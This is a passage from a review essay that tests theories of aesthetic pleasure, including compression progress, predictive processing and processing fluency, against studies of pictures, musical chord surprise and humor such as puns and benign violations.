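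The level stretch is harder to explain, because if pleasure is the rate of learning, it should fall once learning slows. Lingering pleasure from an early burst of learning doesn't seem to account for it. After the picture disappeared, pleasure faded with a time constant of about 70 seconds. At that rate it would have lost about a third of its strength after 30 seconds, but participants reported no such decline while the picture was still there. In Brielmann and Dayan's model, growing ease keeps value constant only if it offsets the shrinking gains from learning. In the example of the warm painting, this requires the gain to count about 2.3 times as much as ease. It would be a strange coincidence if people's weights balanced this way for photographs, furniture and candy alike.

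Participants got the most pleasure from the pictures they brought themselves, although they presumably knew these best. Van de Cruys and colleagues can attribute high ratings of familiar pictures to remembered pleasure, but these participants were reporting what they felt while they looked. However, the pictures also had personal associations. One woman brought a photograph of her fiancé, which Schmidhuber would count as an external reward.

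The method may also have made pleasure look steadier than it was, because holding two fingers still is easier than adjusting them. In a pilot test, though, people could follow changing numbers with their fingers fairly accurately. The study was small, and 30 seconds is too short to show what happens when someone studies a painting for an hour or gets to know a style over weeks. The study counts most heavily against the idea that the pleasure of looking at a picture follows the moment-by-moment rate of learning.

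### What would refute predictive processing?

Predictive processing is a general theory of how the brain works. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, from simple edges up to whole events, and uses the errors to correct its model of the world. *Aesthetics and predictive processing* (Frascaroli, Leder and colleagues, 2024) describes aesthetic pleasure as the positive feedback people get when they make sense of their surroundings more successfully than usual.

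Van de Cruys and colleagues divide aesthetic experience into curiosity, exploration and insight. One of their examples is Édouard Manet's painting of an asparagus that barely contrasts with its background. The viewer notices that something is there, expects to be able to identify it, looks more closely and finds the asparagus. They extend this account to feelings, suggesting that a novel may put into words something the reader had felt but never managed to express, so that the reader's emotions suddenly make more sense.

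The predictive-processing account mainly adds the viewer's expected rate of progress to Schmidhuber's theory. Suppose two people each save 60 bits a minute on the same painting, but one expected to save 20 and the other 100. Under Schmidhuber's formula, both should be equally interested. Under the predictive-processing account, the first should be delighted and the second disappointed. The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dubey and colleagues, in which people had stronger Aha experiences when they solved a puzzle faster than they had expected. But the Super Mario players preferred levels that matched their labels, which is evidence against it.

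Apart from this prediction, the theory is hard to refute. If someone enjoys a work that never makes sense, Van de Cruys and colleagues can reply that the person still expects to make progress, or has realized that the confusion is the point. If someone dislikes it, they can reply that the person no longer trusts that there is anything to find. If someone judges a picture in an instant, they can reply that the whole process was very short. They acknowledge that their account may seem to explain too much, since it applies equally to detective stories, puzzles and internet memes.

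They do make some testable claims. One is that further encounters with a work are "faint copies" of the first unless the viewer discovers something new. They also claim that people persist with a puzzling picture out of trust that a human being put something into it, and they call this a crucial difference from AI-generated art. An experimenter could test this by showing people the same puzzling picture, telling half of them that an AI had made it, and comparing how soon each group gives up. If the label made no difference, that would be evidence against this part of the theory.

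The expected rate of progress is the best thing to test, because experimenters can change it without changing the picture. Van de Cruys and colleagues point out that such research doesn't need real artworks, and two-tone images would do. The experimenter could tell some people that most viewers recognize the object within five seconds and others that it usually takes a minute, then compare people who took equally long to recognize it. If both groups enjoyed the moment equally, even though what they were told had changed how long they expected to take, the theory would lose the part that most clearly separates it from Schmidhuber's.

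## Does resolved surprise explain pleasure in music?

A composer can lead listeners to expect one chord, surprise them with another, and then make sense of it with what follows, all within a few seconds. Researchers can study this kind of resolved surprise more easily in music than in painting because a song is a sequence of events, and they can estimate how likely each event was from thousands of other songs.

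### Four chords

Much of this research uses IDyOM (Information Dynamics of Music), a program that counts how often chords or notes follow one another, both in a large collection of music and in the piece so far. It uses these counts to give every possible next chord a probability. The table shows the entropy and surprisal for an example in C major with invented probabilities.

| Chord played | What the model expected | Entropy before (bits) | Surprisal after (bits) |
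|---|---|---|---|
| C | C 80%, four others 5% each | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| F | F 50%, eight others 6.25% each | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| G | G 40%, C 30%, A minor 20%, D minor 10% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| A minor | C 90%, A minor 5%, F 4%, A-flat 1% | 0.6 | 4.3 |

Before the F, the model spreads its probability over several chords, and F is the most likely of them. After the G, it assigns almost all the probability to a return to C, but A minor comes instead. Musicians call this move from G to A minor a deceptive cadence.

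### Where surprises please

Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure*, calculated the uncertainty and surprise of about 80,000 chords from US pop songs. Thirty-nine listeners heard 30 chord sequences from the songs and moved a slider to show how pleasant they found each chord, which produced average ratings for 1,009 chords. The researchers had removed the melodies and lyrics and given every chord the same length.

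Pleasure was high when a chord surprised listeners who had been confident of another (the A minor in the example) and when an expected chord came in an uncertain context (the F). On a graph of pleasure against surprise and uncertainty, the ratings form a saddle.

The saddle is very uneven, according to a reanalysis of the same ratings in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2024). At average uncertainty, an increase of one standard deviation in surprise made a chord 0.32 standard deviations less pleasant. The table shows the estimated pleasantness of chords one standard deviation above or below average in surprise and uncertainty, with zero as average pleasantness.

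| | Unsurprising chord | Surprising chord |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly certain context | +0.34 | −0.06 |
| Uncertain context | +0.30 | −0.58 |

The clearest result is that people dislike surprising chords in uncertain contexts. According to these estimates, surprise increases pleasure only when uncertainty is at least 2.7 standard deviations below average, which means the next chord seems almost inevitable. If surprise and uncertainty varied independently, they and their interaction would explain about 14% of the variance in average pleasantness. A predictor of that strength would correctly order about 62% of random pairs of chords, and fewer for a single listener.

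*Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern with whole melodies. In a brain scanner, 24 people listened to 50 unaccompanied melodies of about 30 seconds each and rated their liking with a joystick. They liked melodies that were high in both average uncertainty and average surprise much less than the rest. Unlike in the chord study, liking also declined for the most surprising melodies when uncertainty was low.

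Surprise alone explained 46.2% of the variance in liking, and a model that added uncertainty and the interaction explained 49.6%. These figures include differences in how generously people rated everything, so they aren't comparable with the 14% for chords. Still, the saddle added little to the simpler finding that people preferred less surprising melodies. Gold and colleagues suspect that scanner noise made listeners less tolerant of surprises. In the group's earlier study, which didn't use a scanner, people liked melodies of intermediate complexity best.

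### Two kinds of surprise

In 2024, Cheung and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them musicians, how surprising they found each chord, and compared the answers with the predictions of four computer models. IDyOM predicted the answers best, especially for musicians. The next best model simulates the ear and a few seconds of auditory memory. It measures how different a chord sounds from what came just before, without using any information about which chords usually follow which. The other two models had worked in earlier experiments but failed in this one, so a researcher who had used only one of them might have concluded that surprise hardly matters.

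The two successful models measured different kinds of surprise, which had opposite effects on pleasure. An increase of one standard deviation in learned surprise, as measured by IDyOM, made a chord 0.31 standard deviations less pleasant at average uncertainty. The same increase in sensory surprise made it 0.19 standard deviations more pleasant. Listeners seem to like chords that sound fresh but follow the usual rules of harmony. A formula that added all surprise into a single total in bits would obscure this difference, because the two effects would partly cancel out.

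This is also hard for fluency theory to explain. A chord that contrasts with the previous sound should be harder to process, yet people liked the contrast. Cheung and colleagues suggest that listeners react quickly to the sound itself and more slowly to the musical structure. Graf and Landwehr also propose a fast and a slow reaction to art, but in their model the fast pleasure comes from ease of processing.

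### Tension and release

A surprising chord may be unpleasant when it arrives but still improve the song if the relief that follows is pleasant enough. Ratings of single chords could miss this benefit. In *A Statistical Analysis of the Relationship between Harmonic Surprise and Preference*, Miles, Rosen and Grzywacz (2017) looked for it in 545 US hits from 1958 to 1991. They ranked the songs by highest chart position and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter.

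The top songs had slightly more surprising chords, with an average surprisal of 5.31 bits compared with 4.84 in the bottom songs. A random top song would have a higher average than a random bottom song about 58% of the time. The difference came from the verses. Choruses were no more surprising in the top songs than in the bottom ones, so surprisal in the top songs tended to drop when the chorus began. Among songs where surprisal fell from verse to chorus, it fell by 2.15 bits in the top songs and 0.95 bits in the bottom ones.

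These results fit the idea that listeners enjoy the release of tension, but they also fit the idea that listeners enjoy surprising verses. The more surprising a verse is, the more surprise can fall when the chorus begins. Miles and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. They also counted each change from verse to chorus separately, although some songs contributed several, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Genre accounted for about three times as much of the variation in surprise as chart success did.

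Their measure of surprise is also cruder than IDyOM's because it depends only on how rare a chord is in the whole collection. A rare chord counts as surprising even if the listener has already heard it four times in the same verse. This may be one reason surprise is associated with chart success but with lower ratings in the laboratory. Another is that record sales depend on many things besides chords.

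In *Bodily maps of uncertainty and surprise in musical chord progression*, Daikoku, Tanaka and Yamawaki (2024) tested release more directly by playing eight types of four-chord sequence to 527 people. Sequences of four predictable chords felt the most positive, closely followed by those in which three predictable chords created a confident expectation and the fourth broke it. Sequences in which a predictable chord followed three surprising ones felt less positive than either, although the last chord should have brought relief. But people rated the whole sequence, including its three uncomfortable chords, so their relief at the end may not have shown in the ratings.

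The sequences that ended with an unsurprising chord in an uncertain context also felt less positive than the two favorites. The experiment therefore supports only one of the two high points of the 2019 saddle, the one for a surprising chord in a predictable context.

Korkor, Noreika and colleagues (2025), in *Relationships Between Surprise, Liking, and Error Perception in Musical Listening*, found no pleasant surprises. They replaced one note in short melodies with alternatives ranging from very likely to very unlikely. In two experiments with classical melodies (182 and 93 people) and one with jazz (105 people), liking fell steadily as the note became less predictable. In the first experiment, predictability explained 61% of the variance in average liking across 200 versions of the melodies. Listeners tolerated odd notes more in jazz, where they became more likely than not to hear a note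 as a mistake when its probability fell below about 1 in 1,400, compared with about 1 in 380 in the second classical experiment.

The researchers tested surprise without resolution, because they changed one note in each of these melodies and nothing that followed made sense of it. They also told listeners to expect errors. Someone who hears an odd note as a mistake probably won't look for a pattern that explains it, though a listener who trusts the composer might.

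### Ease, surprise or learning?

People like surprising chords least in uncertain contexts, which counts against the idea that surprise is pleasant in itself. Fluency theory fits the evidence better, because the most consistent finding is that people prefer what they expect. Relative fluency, or processing that goes better than expected, also explains why an expected chord can please in an uncertain context. In the example, the second chord took only one bit, against an expected 2.5. But neither kind of fluency explains why people sometimes enjoy a chord that defies a confident prediction. The A minor took 4.3 bits, against an expected 0.6, so it should have been the least pleasant of the four.

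Learning might explain it. Gold and colleagues suggest that a surprise shows confident listeners that they have more to learn, while an expected event shows uncertain listeners that their guess was right. But people dislike surprises in uncertain contexts, even though listeners who are uncertain because they don't know the style could learn the most from a surprising chord. A defender could reply that the music seems random to these listeners, so they don't expect to learn anything. Measuring entropy can't show whether this is right, because entropy is equally high when a listener lacks knowledge and when the music really is unpredictable.

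*Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (beim Graben, 2025) proposes that an event affects a listener most when it combines novelty with confirmation. A simple version multiplies an event's surprisal by its probability. The product is highest, at 0.53 bits, for a chord with a probability of about 37%, compared with 0.14 bits at 90% and 0.07 bits at 1%. The full model, which describes how each event changes the listener's beliefs, reproduces the general shape of the 2019 ratings but does not predict their exact values.

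The evidence favors fluency as the main influence on these ratings. Learning may explain the pleasure of a well-placed surprise, but that effect is small and varies between studies.

None of these studies measured compression progress. A listener who hears a 4.3-bit chord followed by a 0.2-bit chord has not necessarily learned anything, because the second chord may just be easier to predict. Progress requires a saving on the same material. Suppose the song repeats its four chords, and IDyOM has raised the probability of A minor from 5% to 50% by the repeat. The chord now takes 1 bit instead of 4.3, a saving of 3.3 bits. Researchers could calculate this saving for every repeated passage and test whether it predicts pleasure better than surprisal does. They would also need to compare the model's saving with listeners' own predictions or ratings of surprise. In 2024, Cheung and colleagues called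 it plausible that music rewards people with chances to learn, but wrote that evidence was still lacking.

Korkor and colleagues came close to such a test by playing some jazz melodies three times in a row. Surprise fell with each repetition, but liking did not change. This counts against the idea that people like music more as it becomes easier to process, but it doesn't refute compression progress, because listeners were apparently still learning the melody at the third hearing.

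### Beyond Western chords

Harmony is only part of what people enjoy in a song. *Body maps of the sensation of musical groove* found that pleasure and the urge to move were both greatest when the beat was moderately uncertain, though this relationship differed between genres. IDyOM predicts each chord from the ones just before it, so it can't represent how it feels when an opening theme returns after ten minutes. It also leaves out lyrics and personal memories.

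Most neuroscience research on musical pleasure has used Western music in major and minor keys, according to the review *Atonal Music*. Cheung and colleagues used a model trained on US hits from before 1992. Someone who grew up with Indian ragas would have different expectations, and researchers would have to train a model on ragas to estimate them. Cheung and colleagues say their findings still need testing in other styles.

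Even listeners from the same culture differ. *Music and awe* describes an experiment in which people without musical training liked simple chords best, while musicians tended to prefer more complex ones. Frank and Harrison (2026) note in *Modeling individual differences in chord pleasantness judgments* that researchers know relatively little about how chord judgments vary between listeners.

### Songs people know by heart

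People keep playing their favorite songs long after they have learned them. Miles and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study by Salimpoor and colleagues in which listeners' brains released dopamine during passages that gave them chills, even though they knew the music very well. If pleasure came from learning the piece, these listeners should have felt little of it.

The best reply uses music researcher David Huron's distinction between listeners' expectations about a style, which they learned from thousands of songs, and their memories of particular pieces. According to Korkor and colleagues, experiments generally find that expectations about style override memories of the piece. Someone who knows that the A minor is coming may therefore still feel the pull towards C, and the chord can surprise them even on the hundredth hearing.

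This reply can explain why a familiar song still surprises listeners, but not how it still gives them compression progress. If a listener's expectations about style are the same after a hundred hearings, the listener has not found a shorter way to encode the song. If they have changed, the surprise should have faded. Repetition does weaken a brain response to surprising chords, which is some evidence of fading. Cheung and colleagues report that repeated listening has increased liking in some studies and reduced it in others. They suggest that sensory surprise might recover between hearings a week apart, because it depends on the last few seconds of sound. Listeners could then enjoy the same contrast every week without learning anything new.

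A defender of compression progress could say that people still enjoy a familiar symphony because it contains more patterns than anyone finds in ten hearings, and because they forget some patterns and can discover them again. To rule out these explanations, researchers could play people the same short, initially unfamiliar chord sequences every week for several months, each time asking them to predict the next chord and rate their pleasure. If pleasure lasted long after predictions had stopped improving, learning could not be its source.

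## Does resolving an incongruity make something funny?

In 1972, the psychologist Jerry Suls proposed a two-stage theory of jokes. The punchline first violates what the setup led people to expect, and they then look for a rule that makes it follow from the setup after all. In this theory, people laugh if they find the rule and stay puzzled if they don't. A surprising chord can also please listeners when the next few chords resolve it, but it seldom makes them laugh.

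Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, discusses Suls's example in which a jury finds O'Riley not guilty of armed robbery, and he asks whether this means he can keep the money. An innocent man would have no money to keep, so the question makes no sense until the listener realizes that O'Riley is guilty and has revealed it.

Ritchie wanted to turn the theory into a computer program but found it too vague. Suls assumed that listeners to the O'Riley joke expect him to ask whether he can go, but Ritchie sees no evidence that they expect any particular remark. Researchers also use "incongruity" for different things, such as a clash between punchline and setup or an event that is absurd in itself. They even disagree about how people understand a children's riddle in which a cookie cries because its mother has been "a wafer" so long. One psychologist thought people first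 take the word to mean a biscuit and then discover "away for". Others reported that most people hear "away for" first.

### One pun, two explanations

*The Funny Thing About Incongruity* (Kao, Levy and Goodman, 2013) uses the pun "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out." In Suls's first stage, the reader expects "hair" and finds "hare", which makes no sense as a sign of anger. In the second, the reader remembers that magicians pull rabbits out of hats and notices that the two words sound alike, so "hare" now fits both the magician's act and his anger.

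The compression account describes the same events in bits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reader first gives "hare" a probability of 1/4,096, which takes 12 bits. Once the reader sees that the word has to sound like "hair" and suit a magician, its probability might rise to 1/4, which takes 2 bits. The fun is the 10 bits saved, minus the bits needed to describe the rule, which are few for someone who has read many puns. If the sentence were about a professor instead, the reader could still notice that the words sound alike, but wouldn't see why the writer chose "hare." The word might then take 6 bits, a smaller saving. People found the professor version much less funny, as both theories predict.

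Misprints are a problem for both the compression account and Suls's theory. Suppose the text said that the magician pulled his "hiar" out. The word takes many bits to encode until the reader sees that two letters are swapped, and very few afterwards. The saving could be as large as for the pun, but nobody laughs. Suls's theory has the same problem because "it's a misprint" is also a rule that makes the word fit. To exclude misprints, a theorist would have to say which kinds of rule are funny.

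*Telling the world's least funny jokes* (Westbury, Shaoul and colleagues, 2016) describes a possible explanation from Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams, who suggested in 2011 that humor may have evolved to reward people for checking whether their beliefs are consistent. Mirth would then be the pleasure of catching a mistaken assumption, such as that O'Riley is innocent. This weakens the link between humor and compression, because catching a small error can be hilarious even if it saves hardly any bits.

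In 2007, Wallace Chafe proposed instead that people laugh at situations that would be counterproductive to take seriously, and that laughing keeps these situations out of their store of knowledge. The pun fits his view better, since nobody learns anything about magicians from it.

### Scoring puns

Kao and colleagues calculated two scores for each sentence. Ambiguity is the entropy of the choice between the two meanings, given the other words. It is 1 bit if "hare" and "hair" seem equally likely and 0 if only one is possible. Distinctiveness measures how much the words that support one meaning differ from those that support the other. In the pun, "magician" goes with hares and "pulled" with hair. To find out which words go together, they had 200 people rate 1,460 pairs of words.

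Another 100 people rated the funniness of 235 sentences: 65 puns, 40 copies of puns in which a research assistant had changed one word to spoil the joke, and 130 ordinary sentences. The table gives four examples, with the scores in bits and funniness in standard deviations above or below average.

| Sentence | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out. | 0.82 | 4.9 | 1.71 |
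| The professor got so mad he pulled his hare out. | 0.83 | 3.9 | 0.33 |
| The hare ran rapidly through the fields. | 0.08 | 4.0 | −0.40 |
| Most people have lots of hair on their heads. | 0.00 | 5.7 | −0.34 |

Neither ambiguity nor distinctiveness alone is enough to make a sentence funny. The professor sentence is as ambiguous as the pun, and the most distinctive of the four sentences is about ordinary hair. Distinctiveness seems to matter only when both meanings are plausible.

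Across all 235 sentences, the two scores together explained 14.5% of the variance in funniness, enough to put about 62% of random pairs in the right order. Kao and colleagues' results imply that knowing only which of the three kinds a sentence belonged to would explain about 78%. They had also adjusted two numbers in their model to fit the funniness ratings, so the model would probably do worse on new sentences. The formula captures only a small part of what readers notice when they recognize a pun. It doesn't account for word order, for example, so it gives a low score to a popular pun about successful actors who were "on a role".

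### Recognizing jokes and ranking them

*What's in a pun?* distinguishes joke competence, the ability to tell whether a text is a joke, from humor competence, the ability to appreciate a text one already knows is a joke. A formula can succeed at the first and fail at the second.

He, Peng and Liang (2019), in *Pun Generation with Surprise*, tested several measures on both tasks. Their own measure, local-global surprisal, compares the pun word with the word it replaces, first in its immediate surroundings and then in the whole sentence. Given only the nearest words, "hair" might be 1,000 times as likely as "hare". Given the whole sentence, which mentions a magician, it might be only 8 times as likely. "Hare" is then 10 bits more surprising than "hair" in the first case and 3 bits in the second, and the score is the ratio, 3.3.

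This measure resembles compression progress because it is higher when surprise shrinks as the reader reads more of the sentence. But the reader sees "magician" before "hare", so the measure compares nearby words with distant ones, not an earlier moment with a later one. It also divides the two surprise values, whereas Schmidhuber would subtract them.

He et al. collected ratings of 130 sentences, including 33 puns. They also used 398 sentences, including 141 puns, from a later, larger collection by Kao et al. The table shows how each measure correlated with funniness. Unusualness is how improbable a sentence is, given how common its words are.

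| Measure | Puns and ordinary sentences (He) | Puns and ordinary sentences (Kao) | Puns only (He) | Puns only (Kao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-global surprisal | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Ambiguity | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distinctiveness | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Unusualness | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Ambiguity distinguishes puns from ordinary sentences well but doesn't help rank puns by funniness, presumably because nearly every pun has two plausible meanings. The documentation of the Linglib software library gives a similar result from Kao and colleagues' 2016 paper, in which ambiguity correlated with the funniness of puns at only 0.03. Only distinctiveness ranked puns better than chance could easily explain, and it would put about 59 to 64% of random pairs in the right order.

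A defender of compression progress could cite this as some support. If the man is only tearing out his hair, it is a coincidence that he is a magician. The second meaning also explains the word "magician", so the reader saves bits on more than the pun word. This saving might be larger when the two meanings divide the sentence more clearly between them. However, He and colleagues did not calculate it, and there may be other explanations, such as readers simply admiring a pun in which every word has a purpose.

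They also tested whether puns need surprise by undoing them. For example, in a sentence about a cow that saved someone's life, they changed "bovine intervention" to "divine intervention". The average funniness of these sentences fell from 1.13 standard deviations above the mean to 0.05. Only local-global surprisal clearly distinguished the puns from the undone versions, with a correlation of 0.48.

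He and colleagues found that their measure was not enough to write new puns, so they used a recipe instead. Their program took an ordinary sentence about hair, replaced "hair" with "hare" and put a related word near the beginning, as in "the greyhound stopped to get a hare cut". People judged 31% of its attempts to be successful puns, compared with 9% for an earlier neural network. They concluded that no single measure was reliable enough for a program to write good puns by maximizing it.

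Jokes that aren't puns are even harder to tell apart from other text. Xie, Li and Pu (2020), in *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline*, gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 1,526 two-sentence jokes and as many pairs of sentences from other texts. They averaged the model's entropy and surprisal over the second sentence. Both tended to be higher for jokes, but the scores for jokes and other texts overlapped heavily. Entropy alone classified 57% of the texts correctly, surprisal alone 56%, and both together 58%, compared with 50% by guessing. A classifier that used the meanings of the words in each sentence, regardless of their order, got 82% right. Adding entropy and surprisal raised this to 84%.

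Neither measure depends on whether the surprise makes sense in the end. A newer language model might not do better, because its training text may include many of the jokes. Xie and colleagues tested only whether a text was a joke, so their results don't show whether more surprising jokes are funnier.

### Made-up words

Westbury and colleagues avoided the problem of meaning by using meaningless words. They had 968 students use a 1-to-7 scale to rate the funniness of nearly 6,000 computer-generated strings, such as "inquenter" and "artorts". Five of the six funniest resembled rude words. Of the 287 strings with a rude-looking part, 72% were in the funnier half. The researchers then removed these 287 strings to study the effect of the letters themselves.

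They predicted funniness from a measure they misleadingly called entropy. They multiplied each letter's probability by its surprisal, then averaged the results over the string. A letter that makes up 12% of English text contributes 0.37 bits, and one that makes up 0.1% contributes only 0.01 bits. A low score therefore means the string has rare letters, which most people would call surprising. Westbury (2016) acknowledged in a blog post that the paper had used "entropy" loosely. He also noted that the measure predicts that Dr. Seuss's invented words, such as "wumbus" and "skritz", are funny.

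Strings with rarer letters were indeed rated funnier, but the correlation was only −0.24. That is about 6% of the variance, and enough to order about 58% of random pairs correctly. Noise in the ratings can't be the main reason the correlation was so weak. Two people's ratings correlated at only about 0.13, but about 16 people rated each string, so a perfect predictor could still have reached a correlation above 0.8 with the average ratings.

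The paper also reports a correlation of −0.83 from a later experiment with 200 new strings. That correlation is between the measure and the estimates of a statistical model that already used the measure, so it doesn't show how well letters predict people's ratings. A test in which 55 people chose the funnier of two strings is a better guide. Even the person who agreed most with the prediction agreed with it only 76% of the time.

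People can find the made-up word "wumbus" funny even though it never makes sense, so some amusement is possible without resolving anything. But the amusement was faint, since 43% of all ratings were the lowest possible. Westbury and colleagues think that resolution matters for a good joke, and give the example of a hungry clock that "goes back four seconds", which makes sense once the reader hears "for seconds". If the clock rode a horse instead, the ending would be just as unexpected but merely confusing.

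### Spoiling the punchline

A hint about the punchline should weaken a joke if surprise makes it funny, but strengthen it if ease of processing does. Compression progress, like surprise, seems to predict that a hint would make the joke less funny. If a hint reduced the initial code length of "hare" from 12 bits to 9, the reader would save 7 bits instead of 10.

Sascha Topolinski tested these predictions in *A processing fluency-account of funniness* (2013). Before people rated how funny a joke was, he showed them important nouns from either its punchline or its beginning. He reasoned that insight is a sudden gain in ease of processing. Discover quotes an explanation of a famous joke that may illustrate such an insight. A hunter calls for help because his friend seems to be dead, and the operator tells him to "make sure he's dead." A shot rings out, and the hunter asks, "OK, now what?" The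 shot puzzles readers until they see that the instruction has two meanings.

Scientific American's *Spoilers Can Make a Joke Funnier* reports that the result favored fluency, but that hearing the whole punchline before the setup spoils a joke. A single noun probably makes the punchline easier to read without revealing how it fits. Someone who has just seen "shot", for example, still has to discover the hunter's misunderstanding. A defender of compression progress could also argue that the hint helps people find the connection in time, and that a slightly smaller saving is better than none.

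A newer study gives more support to fluency, according to PsyPost's *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process*. Its four experiments had 999 participants in all. In the first, 248 people rated internet memes, some of which the researchers had made harder to see by darkening them and fading their colors. In the second, 273 people chose between punchlines with similar meanings, such as one that rhymed and one that didn't. The meme experiment is the better test, because people may enjoy rhymes for reasons other than ease of processing.

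In 2021, Caleb Warren, Adam Barsky and Peter McGraw reviewed more than a century of research on humor. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report finding no evidence that surprise is necessary or sufficient for humor. In controlled studies, stand-up routines got more laughs when the punchlines were easier to predict. People also keep laughing at jokes and films they know, and the writers of *South Park* killed the same character in 78 of its first 79 episodes.

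Such familiar jokes are a problem for both compression progress and Suls's theory, which predict that a joke stops being funny once people know it by heart. Defenders of Suls's theory could reply that *South Park* viewers know that the character will die but not how, or that a good comedian can make the wrong interpretation tempting even to people who know the right one. Researchers could test the second reply by asking people what they expect at each point in a familiar joke.

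### Why is a solved crossword not funny?

Canestrari, Dionigi and Zuczkowski (2014) cite Suls among the researchers who treat understanding a joke as a kind of problem solving. If that is right, solving other problems should be funny too. A crossword clue can mislead a solver for minutes and then suddenly make sense, and a mathematical proof can overturn a belief in a single line. People may enjoy both a lot, but they rarely laugh at them.

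Tschacher and Haken (2023), in *A Complexity Science Account of Humor*, suggest that jokes differ from real problems in how likely the final interpretation is. In a joke, people give up an ordinary interpretation for an improbable one, as when an angry man turns out to be producing a rabbit. They suggest that the solution to a real problem, by contrast, is at least as probable as the idea it replaces. They did not test this, and it conflicts with compression progress. An improbable interpretation takes more bits to describe, so, all else equal, solving the real problem should save more bits and be more fun.

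They did test some related predictions, using ratings from 56 people who each saw up to 50 pictures. Most were wordless cartoons, but sixteen were images that keep flipping between two interpretations, like a drawing of a cube that seems to face one way and then the other. The flipping images averaged 2.37 for funniness on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.57 for the rest. Two competing interpretations are therefore not enough to make a picture very funny. The viewer may also need to settle on the second one, but the flipping images also had no story, which could explain their lower ratings.

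Pictures were funnier when independent raters saw more incongruity in them. These ratings account for about 43% of the variance in funniness between pictures, far more than the formulas explained for puns. However, sorting the pictures into three types, one of them the flipping images, accounts for about 49%, so the ratings may reflect little more than the difference between cartoons and optical illusions.

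People also spent less time on funnier pictures, with a correlation of about −0.33. Tschacher and Haken take this as evidence that faster resolution is funnier. But fluency theory predicts the same pattern, and the recorded time included the time people took to choose a rating.

None of these explanations includes what is at stake. Suppose a newspaper reported that a hunter really had shot his friend after misunderstanding an emergency operator. Readers would be confused until they saw the two meanings of the instruction. They would save about as many bits as they do with the joke, but they would be horrified rather than amused.

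### Wrong and harmless at once

McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, propose that people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. They define a violation as anything that threatens a person's sense of how the world ought to be, from a physical attack to a mispronounced word. A violation can seem harmless, or benign, because another norm permits it, because the person doesn't care much about the norm it breaks, or because it is distant or hypothetical. In their view, something is funny if and only if a person sees it as a violation and as benign at the same time.

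This explains the cases that a pure theory of insight can't. A proof usually violates no norm, and the real shooting is far from harmless. It also explains tickling, which involves no hidden rule. A tickle is a mock attack, and children laugh when a parent tickles them but not when a stranger does.

In the first of McGraw and Warren's five experiments, 66 people on a university campus read four stories, each in an improper and an ordinary version. On average, 44% reported laughing at the improper versions and 5% at the ordinary ones. The table gives the results for the improper versions.

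| Improper version | Called it wrong | Laughed | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A son snorts his father's ashes, having promised nothing about them | 82% | 38% | 29% |
| A woman sells her virginity online to pay her family's debts | 78% | 45% | 35% |
| The bride's mother pockets the tips at a wedding | 94% | 32% | 29% |
| A pork company hires a rabbi as its spokesman | 21% | 62% | 12% |

People found the improper versions clearly funnier. But they laughed most at the rabbi story, which they were least likely to call wrong, and least at the theft, which nearly everyone called wrong. Among those who laughed at the rabbi story, about four in five did not call it wrong. McGraw and Warren can reply that hiring the rabbi violates some other norm, or that the theft was not harmless enough. Both replies are reasonable, but the experimenters did not measure whether people saw another norm violation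 or how harmless they found the theft.

Another experiment varied the harm in a tasteless story about a man and his kitten but kept the violation the same. Of the students who read that the kitten purred, 61% found the story amusing, compared with 28% of those who read that it whined. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, though only 36 students took part. More than half of those who read the harmless version felt both amusement and disgust, so people can find something funny without approving of it.

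Warren and McGraw (2016), in *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not*, compared their theory of benign violations with incongruity, which researchers have variously defined as surprise, the juxtaposition of ideas, atypical events or violations. In six studies with more than 1,200 participants, mostly students according to the radio station WKNO FM (2016), benign violations distinguished funny experiences from unfunny ones better than these four definitions did. The theory was less likely to classify joyful, amazing or tragic events as funny. None of the four definitions requires the incongruity to be resolved, so the results count more against theories of incongruity alone than against Suls's theory, which requires resolution.

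The main weakness of benign violation theory is that it can be made to fit almost any joke. A theorist can usually find something to call a violation and, if people laugh, can infer that they found it harmless. The "hare" pun breaks the rule that writers should use the right word, and is harmless because the word suits a magician. But the misprint "hiar" also breaks a rule and harms nobody, and it isn't funny. To explain the difference, the theory has to rely on "hare" being wrong in one way and right in another at the same time, which "hiar" isn't. Suls's second stage, in which people find a way to make the punchline fit, may therefore still be one way that a violation becomes acceptable.

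Researchers could make the theory easier to refute by having one group of people rate how wrong and how harmless each item seems, then using only those ratings to predict how funny another group finds it. They would also need a rule for combining the two ratings, because the theory gives conditions for humor but no way to calculate which of two harmless violations is funnier. A program that applied the theory would need information about what people consider wrong and how much they care, which no measure of description length provides.

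### Who is laughing?

An older explanation of humor is that people laugh when they feel superior to someone. Warren, Barsky and McGraw conclude that superiority is neither necessary nor sufficient for humor. Winning a board game feels good but isn't funny, and the person being tickled laughs more than the person tickling. Feeling superior can still make a joke funnier. In Tschacher and Haken's study, people gave higher ratings to cartoons that invited pleasure at someone else's misfortune, and to those that required working out what the characters were thinking.

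Company and mood also matter. Tschacher and Haken call laughter one of the most contagious forms of bodily expression, so an audience member's laughter may partly reflect how much others are laughing. People who felt more cheerful and alert beforehand gave the same pictures higher ratings, with a correlation of about 0.34, and the pictures' content can't explain that difference.

Groups differ in what they consider a harmless violation. McGraw and Warren had 39 students read about a church that raffled off a large car to attract members. About two-thirds of both churchgoers and others found this disgusting, but 92% of those who never attended church also found it amusing, compared with 62% of churchgoers. A formula based on the text alone would miss this difference.

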